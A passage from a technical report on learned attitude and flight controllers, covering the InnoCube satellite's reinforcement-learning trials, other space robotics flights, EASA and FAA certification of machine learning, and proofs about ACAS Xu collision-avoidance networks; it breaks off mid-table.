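Randomised training only narrowly covered the change in magnetic compensation. On the worst axis, the satellite's magnetism was 0.459 A·m² (ampere square metres), and one coil could cancel about 0.35 A·m². This left about 24 per cent uncancelled, just within the 25 per cent error allowed for in the further training. However, the coils' measured strengths ranged from 0.31 to 0.39 A·m², so the actual remainder could have been slightly above 25 per cent.

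The controller's training did not include the wheel problems. Djebko and colleagues could have added them to the simulator using flight data, but left them out to test whether the controller would cope with conditions it had not met. It did, and they credit its ability to generalise. Feedback may be a simpler explanation for much of the result. Any feedback controller that measures the remaining error every second, as the PD controller also does, will keep correcting it once the wheels respond again. To show that training with the variations made the difference, the team would have had to test networks trained with and without them on the same faults.

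The 2026 survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* treats the flight as an example of diagnosis. Engineers could distinguish a wheel that responded late from a sensor that gave wrong readings by comparing commands, wheel speeds and attitude. They could not have done this from the network or its score.

### Protection during the test

Before the flights, the team analyzed possible failures in the way ECSS recommends. The main danger was that the satellite could spin fast, which could strain its flexible antennas, weaken the radio link and reduce solar power. This could result from a bad wheel command, a wrong magnetorquer command that lasted too long, or switching off a fast wheel, which would transfer the wheel's angular momentum to the satellite.

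Limits on wheel speed and torque restrict how fast even a faulty controller can make the satellite spin. A separate monitor runs in parallel and checks the telemetry against set limits. If the satellite exceeds one, for instance by turning faster than 20 degrees per second, the monitor disables the learned controller and the satellite goes idle, with no commands sent to the wheels or magnetorquers. The software later turns the wheels off, and an operator has to reset the system before another test. Experiments were limited to 15 minutes to protect the satellite and save power.

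The separate check on turning rate is necessary because the relaxed wheel limit does not by itself keep the satellite below 20 degrees per second. Given the published inertias, a wheel on the long axis that stops from 700 rpm would leave a previously still satellite spinning at about 24 degrees per second. The original limit of 500 rpm would have kept this to 17. The monitor's response, turning the wheels off, could in an unlucky case add to the spin.

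No flight triggered the monitor. This is a good sign for the controller, but it means the flights did not test whether the safeguards would catch a real failure in time.

### Missions without a safe idle state

InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and generates more power than it uses even while tumbling, so its fallback can be to do nothing. The cage does not need to hand over to another controller, and the satellite can drift until someone on the ground has found the fault.

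Most spacecraft could not rely on this. Chapin and colleagues point out that most modern spacecraft hold a particular orientation to keep sunlight on their panels, dishes aimed at the Earth and instruments aimed at their targets. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safe mode in which a satellite turns its panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. Turning the panels towards the Sun is an attitude manoeuvre, so the satellite still needs a working controller.

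A satellite with solar panels on one side may run out of power if it tumbles. A deep-space probe that communicates through a narrow-beam dish may lose contact, and a telescope may expose its optics to direct sunlight. A spacecraft approaching another will keep drifting towards it if commands stop. A communications satellite might survive tumbling, but its beams would move off its customers and service would stop. Like ECSS's Moon lander, these missions would need a conventional backup. The PD rule could serve as one, although the cage did not switch to it on InnoCube. Engineers would have to test the handover with a wheel that responds late.

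### Seven turns on 17 December

The main test consisted of seven turns in one 15-minute session, with a new command every two minutes. The first turn started about 27 degrees from the target, and the other six were all the same 120-degree turn. A turn counted as settled once the error on every axis stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds. Djebko and colleagues then simulated the same turns and compared both sets of results with a similar session under the PD controller on 15 December. The table gives settling times in seconds.

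| Turn | Learned controller in orbit | Learned controller in simulation | PD controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 14 | Not settled |
| 2 | 92 | 38 | Not settled |
| 3 | 66 | 38 | 66 |
| 4 | 44 | 36 | Not settled |
| 5 | 96 | 38 | 72 |
| 6 | 74 | 38 | 74 |
| 7 | 44 | 36 | Not settled |

The learned controller settled every time, and the errors stayed below 1 degree until the next command. These periods lasted between 24 and 76 seconds, so the test does not show that the controller can hold an attitude for hours. The data contain only one reading every two seconds, so they could miss a brief deviation.

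The settling times measure the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a simulator's behaviour and that of the real system. On average, the turns took almost twice as long in orbit as in simulation. The difference in spread matters even more, with six identical turns taking 36 to 38 seconds in simulation but 44 to 96 seconds in orbit. If a mission had required the satellite to settle within 60 seconds, the controller would have met the requirement in all seven simulated turns but only three of the seven in orbit.

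In a second session, on 15 December, the learned controller made six turns from different starting attitudes, and each settled in 52 to 124 seconds. Five settled faster in simulation than in orbit. The sixth settled more slowly in simulation, taking 96 seconds according to its time stamps (the paper prints 66), compared with 78 in orbit. Because the simulator underestimated five of the settling times and overestimated the other, engineers could not correct its predictions by a fixed factor.

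### Was the learned controller better?

The PD controller met the 1-degree criterion in three of seven turns in the first session and two of six in the second. This comparison favours the learned controller, because the criterion came from the reward used to train it. InnoCube's main mission never needs pointing more accurate than 17 degrees, so the engineers who tuned the PD controller by hand had no reason to aim for 1 degree. When Djebko and colleagues relaxed the criterion, all seven PD turns in the first session passed at 1.8 degrees and all six in the second passed at 2 degrees.

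The PD controller also moved the satellite more smoothly, and when it did settle in the first session, it took 66 to 74 seconds, well within the learned controller's range. Djebko and colleagues therefore call the PD results a reference, not a direct performance comparison. Testing whether learning brings an advantage would require tuning a conventional controller for the same target and flying both with the same limits. Operators have little reason to accept a learned controller, which is harder to check, if a few hours spent tuning two constants in a conventional one would give the same accuracy.

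### Attitude relative to what?

InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that determines a satellite's orientation from the stars, and its other sensors could not provide a continuous, accurate attitude. The team therefore used only the gyroscope, which measures turning rates. Software added up these rates to calculate how far the satellite had turned since the start. Before each repeated turn, the software defined the current attitude as 120 degrees from the target.

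This is a reasonable way to test a controller by itself, since errors in determining the true attitude would otherwise affect the result. But the 1 degree refers to the satellite's calculated attitude, not its true one. Suppose the gyroscope reads 0.02 degrees per second too low on one axis, which is about the typical error the team put in its simulator for that axis. A controller that holds the reading at zero would let the satellite turn 1.2 degrees per minute, or 18 degrees in 15 minutes, while the reported error stayed at zero.

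The criterion also applies to each axis separately, so the combined error can reach about 1.7 degrees. This does not matter for InnoCube, but a mission with a narrow laser or radio beam would have to specify the total error relative to a real target, such as a ground station. The flights did not test total error relative to such a target.

### Feasible, but how reliable?

Before these flights, it was an open question whether a network trained in simulation could control a real satellite's wheels. One successful flight is enough to show that it can, but not to establish how often the controller will fail.

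With the formula for failure-free trials, seven successes give

1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

so at 95 per cent confidence the data are compatible with a failure in up to about 35 per cent of such turns. Counting the six successes of the second session as well lowers the bound to about 21 per cent. Even these figures are generous, because the turns were far from independent. Six of the first seven were identical and took place within a quarter of an hour, with the same wheels already running and much the same gyroscope error. At seven turns per session, the 3,000 independent successes needed to show a failure probability below one in 1,000 would take more than 400 sessions.

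The flights also left out most of the conditions a reliability requirement would have to cover, including a failed wheel, radiation damage to the network's weights, and years of wear. Engineers can simulate these conditions or test them on the ground, but the spread in settling times suggests that relying on the simulator alone would be risky.

On 11 November, the University of Würzburg announced in its press release *World Premiere in Space* (2025) that its team had shown that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". At that time the evidence consisted of the October turn and some successful follow-up tests. Even with the December results, "reliably" has little support. "Safety-critical" fits even less well, because the team had arranged the test so that a failed turn would not endanger the satellite. The same applies to the researchers' view, reported in Semafor's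 *AI controls satellite in orbit for first time* (2025), that the result shows AI can be used safely in space. The test's safeguards made the experiment safe, and a satellite that can't tumble harmlessly would need different ones.

The press release also describes a new class of controllers as "intelligent, adaptive and self-learning", but the network did not learn in orbit. Its weights stayed fixed during every flight, and when the limits changed, people wrote a new reward and retrained it on the ground. Space.com's *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself* went further, reporting that the satellite changed its attitude "without any human input", but people chose the target, the limits and the time of the test. The network chose the wheel torques by itself, as the PD controller already did before the experiment.

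The university's claim about deep space has more substance. A probe far from Earth may encounter conditions that nobody could model before launch, and InnoCube's network handled wheel faults that its simulator did not include. But a distant probe is also one of the missions without a safe idle state. In their paper, Djebko and colleagues more cautiously describe the method as an addition to established control theory and call for more research on formal verification.

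### An earlier attempt on OPS-SAT

Airbus had tried to fly a learning attitude controller in 2022, on the European Space Agency's experimental satellite OPS-SAT. *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hybrid design called HOPAS. A conventional controller keeps the satellite stable from the start, and a neural network adds a correction that it improves by trial and error in orbit. In a simulation of the Solar Orbiter spacecraft with unexpected wheel friction, HOPAS reduced the pointing error to almost a tenth of what engineers achieved by retuning the controller by hand.

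The network never ran in orbit. The experiment used a separate computer, which had to request attitude data from the satellite's control unit over a slow and unreliable connection. The software was meant to run twice a second, but a request could take more than 13 seconds, and in a three-hour test the connection failed for the entire last hour. Damaged file systems and trouble at the ground station caused further delays, according to ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022). While testing fixed commands to the wheels, the engineers found and corrected a sign error in a signal. In a working control loop, such an error could have driven the satellite away from its target.

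None of these problems had much to do with machine learning. LeLaR avoided the worst of them because its network ran in the satellite's own attitude-control software. Its task was also easier because a fixed network only has to calculate its commands, while HOPAS would have needed about a day of flight to learn, in sessions of no more than four hours. Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues recommend testing the connections to the hardware before anything else.

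### Trials on free-flying robots and another satellite

Unlike the InnoCube test five months later, the Astrobee flight on the Space Station in May 2025 included a failure. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that moves with electric fans. With a learned policy in place of its standard controller, the robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. On the first attempt to dock, the position error exceeded a set threshold, and the software automatically switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A person then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

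This is evidence for a fallback, but it comes from only one event. Chapin and colleagues could not determine what caused it, but suspect the system that calculates the robot's position. The standard controller depends on the same system, so a more serious position error might have made both controllers fail. The learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller, but stayed within the robot's normal tolerances of 10 cm and 20 degrees.

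Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) report in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* that the policy that flew reached its goal in about 92 per cent of cases in the simulator used for training, so they had reason to expect some failures. They trained it in 22 stages, with gradually longer moves and larger changes in the robot's mass. They varied the mass because they did not know whether the robot would carry a payload. A policy trained without these stages succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

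*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of literature up to October 2026, includes no later flight of a learned controller on a free-flying robot. Of the 203 application papers it covers, only three report tests in orbit, and these describe two flights, InnoCube's and Astrobee's. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Task Guidance, Navigation, and Control via Hypernetworks* (2026) presents a controller for Int-Ball2, a Japanese robot on the Station, but it was tested in simulation and on a floating platform on the ground.

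Hobbs and colleagues describe another satellite flight, in which the network had less direct control. It chose the directions in which a small satellite should point, and conventional software operated the wheels. The network had to keep a sensor close to a target direction but at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came too close to the target, the network turned the sensor away, as intended. Before the flight, the team had run thousands of simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with control hardware. In the processor tests, they found that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between them, and that the software had an error in how it calculated the pointing directions.

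After the flight, the team repeated the ground tests with the satellite's actual starting conditions. The attitudes in these tests usually agreed with those in orbit to within 5 degrees. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns, when InnoCube's simulator was also least accurate. Such differences are acceptable under a 30-degree requirement for pointing at the target but too large for InnoCube's 1-degree criterion.

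In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) trained a network on board a satellite and used it to point the satellite at the Moon. The network only located the Moon in camera images, and the existing control system turned the satellite.

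## Aviation rules for machine learning

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified it, so aviation requirements have a legal force that the European space handbook lacks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft types in the EU, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. EASA published its first proposed specifications for machine learning in November 2025. They would make it possible to approve some trained components, but they do not cover reinforcement learning.

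### Severity, probability and assurance levels

Certification starts by assessing what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. For large airliners, the worst effect determines both how probable the failure may be and the function's development assurance level, which sets how thoroughly engineers must check the design.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
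|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much higher workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| No safety effect | A blank entertainment screen | None | E |

The authorities also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely. They are more lenient with small aircraft. FAA guidance has accepted a rate of one catastrophic failure per million hours for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes.

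Probability limits suit parts that break at random. If two independent pumps each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But a programming error is in every copy of the program from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers therefore rely on the assurance level for software instead of a failure rate. The level determines how thoroughly they look for errors during development.

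The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. The authorities accept DO-178C as a way of complying with the law, and nearly all manufacturers use it, though they may propose another method.

DO-178C relies on traceability. For example, if an aircraft must warn its crew when it is below 500 feet and descending with its landing gear up, engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, programmers write code for each, and testers write tests for each. Reviewers then trace forward from the requirements to find any without code or tests, and backward from the code to find any with no corresponding requirement, since such code might do something nobody wanted.

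Testers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, they must run every statement. At level B, they must also test every decision as both true and false, so they need a case with a warning and a case without. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the landing-gear warning, this takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with only one condition false, a different one each time.

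If a network of 10,000 weights, trained on recorded approaches, replaces the warning rule, DO-178C still works for the program that runs the network, because that program traces to a requirement to multiply and add certain numbers. But the decision to warn depends on the weights. If weight 4,217 is 0.083, a reviewer can't trace its value to a requirement that explains why it isn't 0.091, or tell whether it contributes to a false warning in fog. Werner (2025) concludes in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* that a requirements-driven certification framework is unsuitable for data-driven components.

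### Three billion hours

An applicant might propose testing the finished network instead of following the chain. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 3/n shortcut for failure-free trials also applies to flight hours. The table shows how long a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly without a failure to show that the failure rate is below a given limit.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
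|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |

Testing alone is hopeless for catastrophic failures but quite practical for major ones, provided that somebody allows the untested network to fly.

Simulated testing provides evidence only about the simulated world. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would produce three billion hours in about four months. But suppose the simulator omits a kind of icing that aircraft meet in one flight hour out of ten million, and the network always fails in it. The network would pass the whole test and then fail in service at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the target.

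*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues more generally that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a very large space of inputs. This is one reason researchers are interested in mathematical proof, which they have applied to collision-avoidance networks.

### What EASA proposed

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness", on 10 November 2025. EASA issues such specifications by its own decision, and they rank below a regulation. They affect a manufacturer when a regulation refers to them or when EASA includes them in the conditions for certifying a product.

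The proposal builds on a March 2024 concept paper in which EASA set out objectives for machine learning and warned that they were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The paper's four main parts became the themes of the later work: analysing the application, assuring the learning process, designing for human users, and mitigating the remaining risk.

EASA first classifies a system by how people and the system divide the work. The levels below follow a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation authorities, but the examples are invented.

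| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting sensor records |
| 1 | Helps a person perceive, analyse or decide | Suggesting an airport for a diversion |
| 2 | Decides and acts automatically under human oversight | Taxiing while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone nobody is watching |

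The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA explains that assurance requirements also depend on safety impact, as they do for conventional systems, and that the agency is limiting the criticality of AI systems at first. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a secondary account on a site for drone pilots, reports that the draft excludes any system whose failure could be catastrophic and sorts hazards into five classes, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect).

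Organisations would have to declare an operational design domain, as ECSS also recommends. EASA's framework separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its trained part. For example, an automatic taxiing system might have to work at night, while the neural network that processes its camera images only has to work when the taxiway lights are on, because another sensor takes over if the lights fail.

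*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post about EASA's latest concept paper, reports that the agency calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't show which requirement an output came from, but they can show that it occurred under conditions the system was built and tested for. This is much weaker evidence, since a network can still be wrong under those conditions.

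EASA wants evidence that the domain has no untested gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach, in which developers divide the range of each parameter into intervals. Each combination of intervals forms a small box, or hypercube, and developers check how much data it contains and how stable the network is there.

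Developers would have to show that the data represent the declared conditions, trace the data's origin, control its quality, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent. They would also have to check any labels the data need.

**Learning assurance** is EASA's machine-learning counterpart to development assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements broken down along the left side and finished parts tested along the right. EASA's version is a W. Developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour.

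*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* lists the evidence EASA expects from this process, including stable behaviour in rare cases and a bound on generalisation, which is a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new cases than on those in the test. A simple bound, for a finished model tested on n independent new cases, is

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with confidence 1 − δ. If a network fails in 0.5 per cent of a million cases and δ is 0.05, the last term is 0.12 percentage points, so the true rate is at most 0.62 per cent. Halving that term takes four times as many cases. Like the bound for failure-free trials, this one holds only if future cases come from the same mix of conditions as the test cases.

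Explainability has two audiences. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to know in the moment what the system is doing and how far to trust it. Engineers and accident investigators need more technical detail, usually afterwards. For example, a diagram of active network units might help an investigator but would be useless to a pilot who has to act within seconds.

Organisations would monitor machine-learning systems in service by defining measurable performance indicators, looking for deviations and keeping records that investigators can use. Conventional monitors and backups can reduce the remaining risk by limiting the effect of an unexplained error on the aircraft.

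### Reinforcement learning and learning during operation

EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend it to reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Until then, reinforcement learning is outside the scope of the specifications but not prohibited, and developers who use it have no agreed list of evidence to produce.

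EASA told Halldale that continuous or online learning "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers must train offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change. A controller that retrained itself in flight, as the Space Station radio did during its passes, could not comply.

A frozen DRL policy like InnoCube's satisfies the rule on learning during operation, but it still falls outside the proposal because it was trained by reinforcement learning. Two networks with the same size, inputs and task could therefore have different prospects of approval if one learned from labelled examples and the other from a reward.

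EASA began to fill the gap in June with a new draft of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 (EASA, 2026). The agency invited comments until 12 August. The paper is still a draft, and manufacturers would not have to follow even the final guidance.

### The legal position in late 2026

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation on the proposal was due to last three months, but comments did not close until March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that on 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to fields such as airworthiness and air traffic management, but had not yet issued it in September.

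Most of the legal work is in the second proposal. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, covering areas from aircraft design to ground handling. Until it amends them, the general specifications have few regulations to attach to.

The EU's AI Act, a general law that took effect on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these do not apply directly to aircraft components. Instead, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law, to require the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA wrote its proposal in response to that duty.

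Under the AI Act's original timetable, as the Council of the EU describes it, most high-risk provisions would start to apply on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The proposal covers both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation, according to its title in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett*, a document from the Estonian Government Office (Riigikantselei). A delay matters less to an aircraft developer than to, for example, a maker of recruitment software, because the developer has to comply with aviation rules, and the Act's requirements apply to it only once those rules include them.

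Industry is writing its own process standard for developing and approving safety-related aeronautical products that use AI. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The working group has aimed the first edition at models trained offline by supervised learning, so it would not cover DRL either. The group released a draft for open consultation in 2025, and *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, dated August 2026, still cites that draft. The final standard will be voluntary unless an authority accepts it as a means of compliance, as happened with DO-178C.

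In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA identifies the same problem as EASA: systems that learn their behaviour lack the engineering principles that guide conventional design. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which does not, and favours introducing AI gradually. The roadmap does not impose duties on applicants or give them a method of compliance. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA also belonged to the group that helped EASA develop its proposal, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon. In June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Their requirements may therefore converge, but neither agency has committed to a common rule for DRL.

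An authority can already approve novel equipment through a special condition, a requirement it writes for one product because the general specifications don't cover some feature. By 2023, EASA was using special conditions to apply its concept papers to certification projects. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* explains that a special condition is needed because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine-learning systems.

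| Document | Force | Use for a frozen DRL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation and aviation regulations under it | Binding | Apply to the aircraft, but without specific provisions for trained components |
| Special condition | Binding for one product | Possible case by case |
| DO-178C / ED-12C | Voluntary, accepted by authorities | Covers the program that runs the network, not the weights |
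| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | Outside its scope |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Non-binding guidance | Outside its scope |
| EASA concept paper, June 2026 | Draft guidance | Covered |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Voluntary, draft in 2025 | Outside the planned scope of the first edition |
| FAA roadmap | Non-binding plan | No method of compliance |

### An imagined descent controller

Suppose a company trains a DRL policy to manage an airliner's descent from cruising altitude. The policy chooses the rate of descent and the airbrake setting once a second. Its reward rises with the fuel it saves and falls if the aircraft arrives too high or too fast. The weights stay fixed in service, and the pilots can disconnect the controller at any time. If EASA extended its framework to DRL unchanged, the company could easily satisfy some parts of it but could barely satisfy others.

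The controller is level 2 because it acts automatically under supervision. A conventional limiter prevents dangerous speeds, but if the aircraft arrives too high, the pilots have to take over and perhaps circle. The company rates arriving too high as a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour and assurance level C. That rating depends on the pilots noticing in time. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so the company would need simulator trials with real crews who had grown used to a controller that nearly always works.

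The amount of testing required is also manageable. If flights last two hours on average and each has one descent, the limit allows one failure in 50,000 descents. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 150,000 independent descents without a failure, which a hundred processors, each running at 100 times real speed, could simulate in about six hours.

Covering the operational design domain is harder. The company describes the conditions with eight parameters, such as height, speed, weight, wind and distance to the airport, and divides each into ten intervals, which gives 100 million combinations. If each descent passes through 50 of them, covering them all would take at least two million descents. Some combinations are physically impossible, and the company can leave them out if it justifies each exclusion.

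The policy's own actions also determine which states it enters during testing. If it has learned to descend early, its simulated flights will rarely be high up and close to the airport. In service, an air traffic controller may put the aircraft there by keeping it at cruising height for an extra ten minutes. Testers therefore have to start simulated descents in such states deliberately, and EASA's objectives for fixed sets of labelled data do not cover how to choose those states.

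The data requirements fit the descent policy worst. For a camera network, an auditor can pick any training image and ask who took it, where, and who labelled it, but the descent policy learned from hundreds of millions of simulated seconds that existed only during training. The company could make the training repeatable by recording the simulator version, the range of each parameter and the random seeds. To show that the data represent real operation, though, it would have to show that the simulator does, and there is no accepted threshold for how realistic a simulator must be. Separate training and test sets don't solve this, because both come from the same simulator and share its errors.

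The reward adds a problem that supervised learning doesn't have in the same form. Suppose the reward gives one point per kilogram of fuel saved and deducts 50 points for arriving too high. A policy that saves two extra kilograms on every flight but arrives too high on one flight in 100 gains 2 points per flight and loses 0.5 on average. Training will therefore select for this policy, although its failure rate is 500 times the limit. Tests would catch an error this large, but they might miss a policy that arrives too high to save fuel only in a rare combination of wind and weight. The company would need an argument that the best policy under the reward also meets the written requirement, and neither the proposal nor DO-178C has a place for such an argument.

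Explaining the controller's behavior to pilots is also difficult. If the aircraft suddenly levels off, the crew will want to know what the controller will do next, but the policy contains no plan. It calculates one action, waits a second and calculates another. The company could simulate the policy in a model of the aircraft and display the predicted path, which would probably help the crew more than any explanation of the network's internal workings. The company would then also need evidence that the predictions are accurate, particularly in unusual winds.

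Monitoring in service poses no special difficulty, because the company can record fuel use, height on arrival and every time pilots disconnect the controller, regardless of how it was trained. The autopilot's conventional descent mode serves as a backup, but it will usually take over when the aircraft is already too high and too fast, and from some of those positions no controller can reach the runway without circling. The company therefore has to test the backup from the states in which the learned policy fails, rather than from the start of a normal descent.

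### Whether to leave DRL out for now

Regulators have good reasons to leave descent controllers trained by reinforcement learning out of their rules for now. The missing evidence concerns the simulator and the reward, which determine what the controller learns. Specifications written before anyone knows what evidence is adequate could be worse than none, because applicants would meet them and everyone would assume the controllers were safe. Passengers would also lose little by waiting, since conventional descent modes work well and a learned one might save some fuel.

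The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose decision-making cannot be understood are unsuitable for aircraft. This would exclude most level 2 systems, regardless of how they were trained. The association's argument is against delegating decisions, and it gives no reason to treat a DRL policy differently from a supervised network with the same authority.

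With DRL left out, developers do not know what to work towards. A company can ask for a special condition, but it then has to negotiate the evidence for a single product, and the next authority or project may not accept the same evidence. Investors are unlikely to pay for years of testing on those terms. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no level 2 approvals before 2035, which would leave plenty of time to write guidance but very little reason to develop a product now.

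Regulators also want operating experience before they approve a new kind of component, but nobody can gain it without approval. According to mefby, the June 2026 concept paper partly addresses this by letting systems collect data in "shadow operations". Like the shadow deployments in the ECSS handbook, these would not show how the descent controller responds to the results of its own actions.

A limit based on the training method is easy to get around. A company could record the actions of its deep reinforcement learning policy in a million simulated descents and train a second network to imitate them. This would be supervised learning, with the recorded actions as labels, and the data would be traceable and divided into sets. Read literally, EASA's proposal would cover the second network. But that network would also inherit every fault of the original reward and simulator, and an assessor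 who examined only its training data would have no reason to look for them.

Excluding DRL is therefore easiest to justify for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, because testing can't make up for the missing evidence. The exclusion is harder to justify for minor and some major functions that have a proven conventional backup. For these, 150,000 simulated descents followed by closely monitored flights could provide considerable evidence, and EASA's limit on criticality already excludes the most dangerous uses. Approving a few such functions by special condition and publishing the evidence would also give EASA and the FAA a basis for a general rule.

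## Collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft: proof and fallback

One of the most popular test cases for mathematical proofs about neural networks is a set of small networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. Each network has only five inputs, and an exact table lists the correct outputs. Solvers now prove statements about these networks in seconds, but the networks can still steer an aircraft into a collision.

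### From a decision table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modeled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. They used dynamic programming, a method that calculates the best decisions directly from a model, to find the expected cost of every action in every state, and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system finds the entry nearest to the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The choices are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

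There are five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million combinations of distance, direction, relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds and the time until they lose vertical separation. Each table takes up 944 MB, which is too much for many flight computers, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

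Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate the scores, one for each pairing of the five possible previous advisories with nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. According to Pagetti (2023), the networks reduced the memory needed from 4 GB to 3 MB.

This is supervised learning rather than DRL, because the networks learned from the table's scores without trying actions or receiving rewards. The calculation that produced the table accounts for future consequences, as DRL does, but it uses known transition probabilities instead of trial and error.

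The networks also date from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, not the standardised version. Boniol and colleagues, by contrast, describe the tables they used as certified and in operation. Flaws in the networks and proofs about them are therefore not evidence about the safety of the standardised system.

In simulation, the networks performed as well as the original table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables point by point, they agreed in 92 to 99 per cent of the states that need no turn, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that do. The networks can differ from the tables and still perform as well, because a left turn and a right turn may avoid the same intruder almost equally well. Some of the disagreement may also come from version differences, because the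 newer tables have ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation and the networks have nine.

### How a solver proves a property

A typical property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed limit c:

s_clear(x) ≤ c for every x in X

X is a box, a set of inputs in which each quantity lies between a lower and an upper limit. The solver looks for a counterexample, an input in the box whose score is above c. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the box. Even if the property holds, the network may output a turn advisory, because another advisory may have a lower score.

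The difficulty comes from the hidden units. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is "on" when z is positive and "off", with an output of zero, otherwise. If every unit's state is fixed, the solver can treat the whole network as a set of linear equations.

The two-unit network from the discussion of formal methods in the ECSS handbook shows how this helps:

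y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

For x between −1 and 2, separate bounds on the two terms are again too loose to prove a limit of 1.5 on y. Splitting the units into cases gives an exact answer.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output y |
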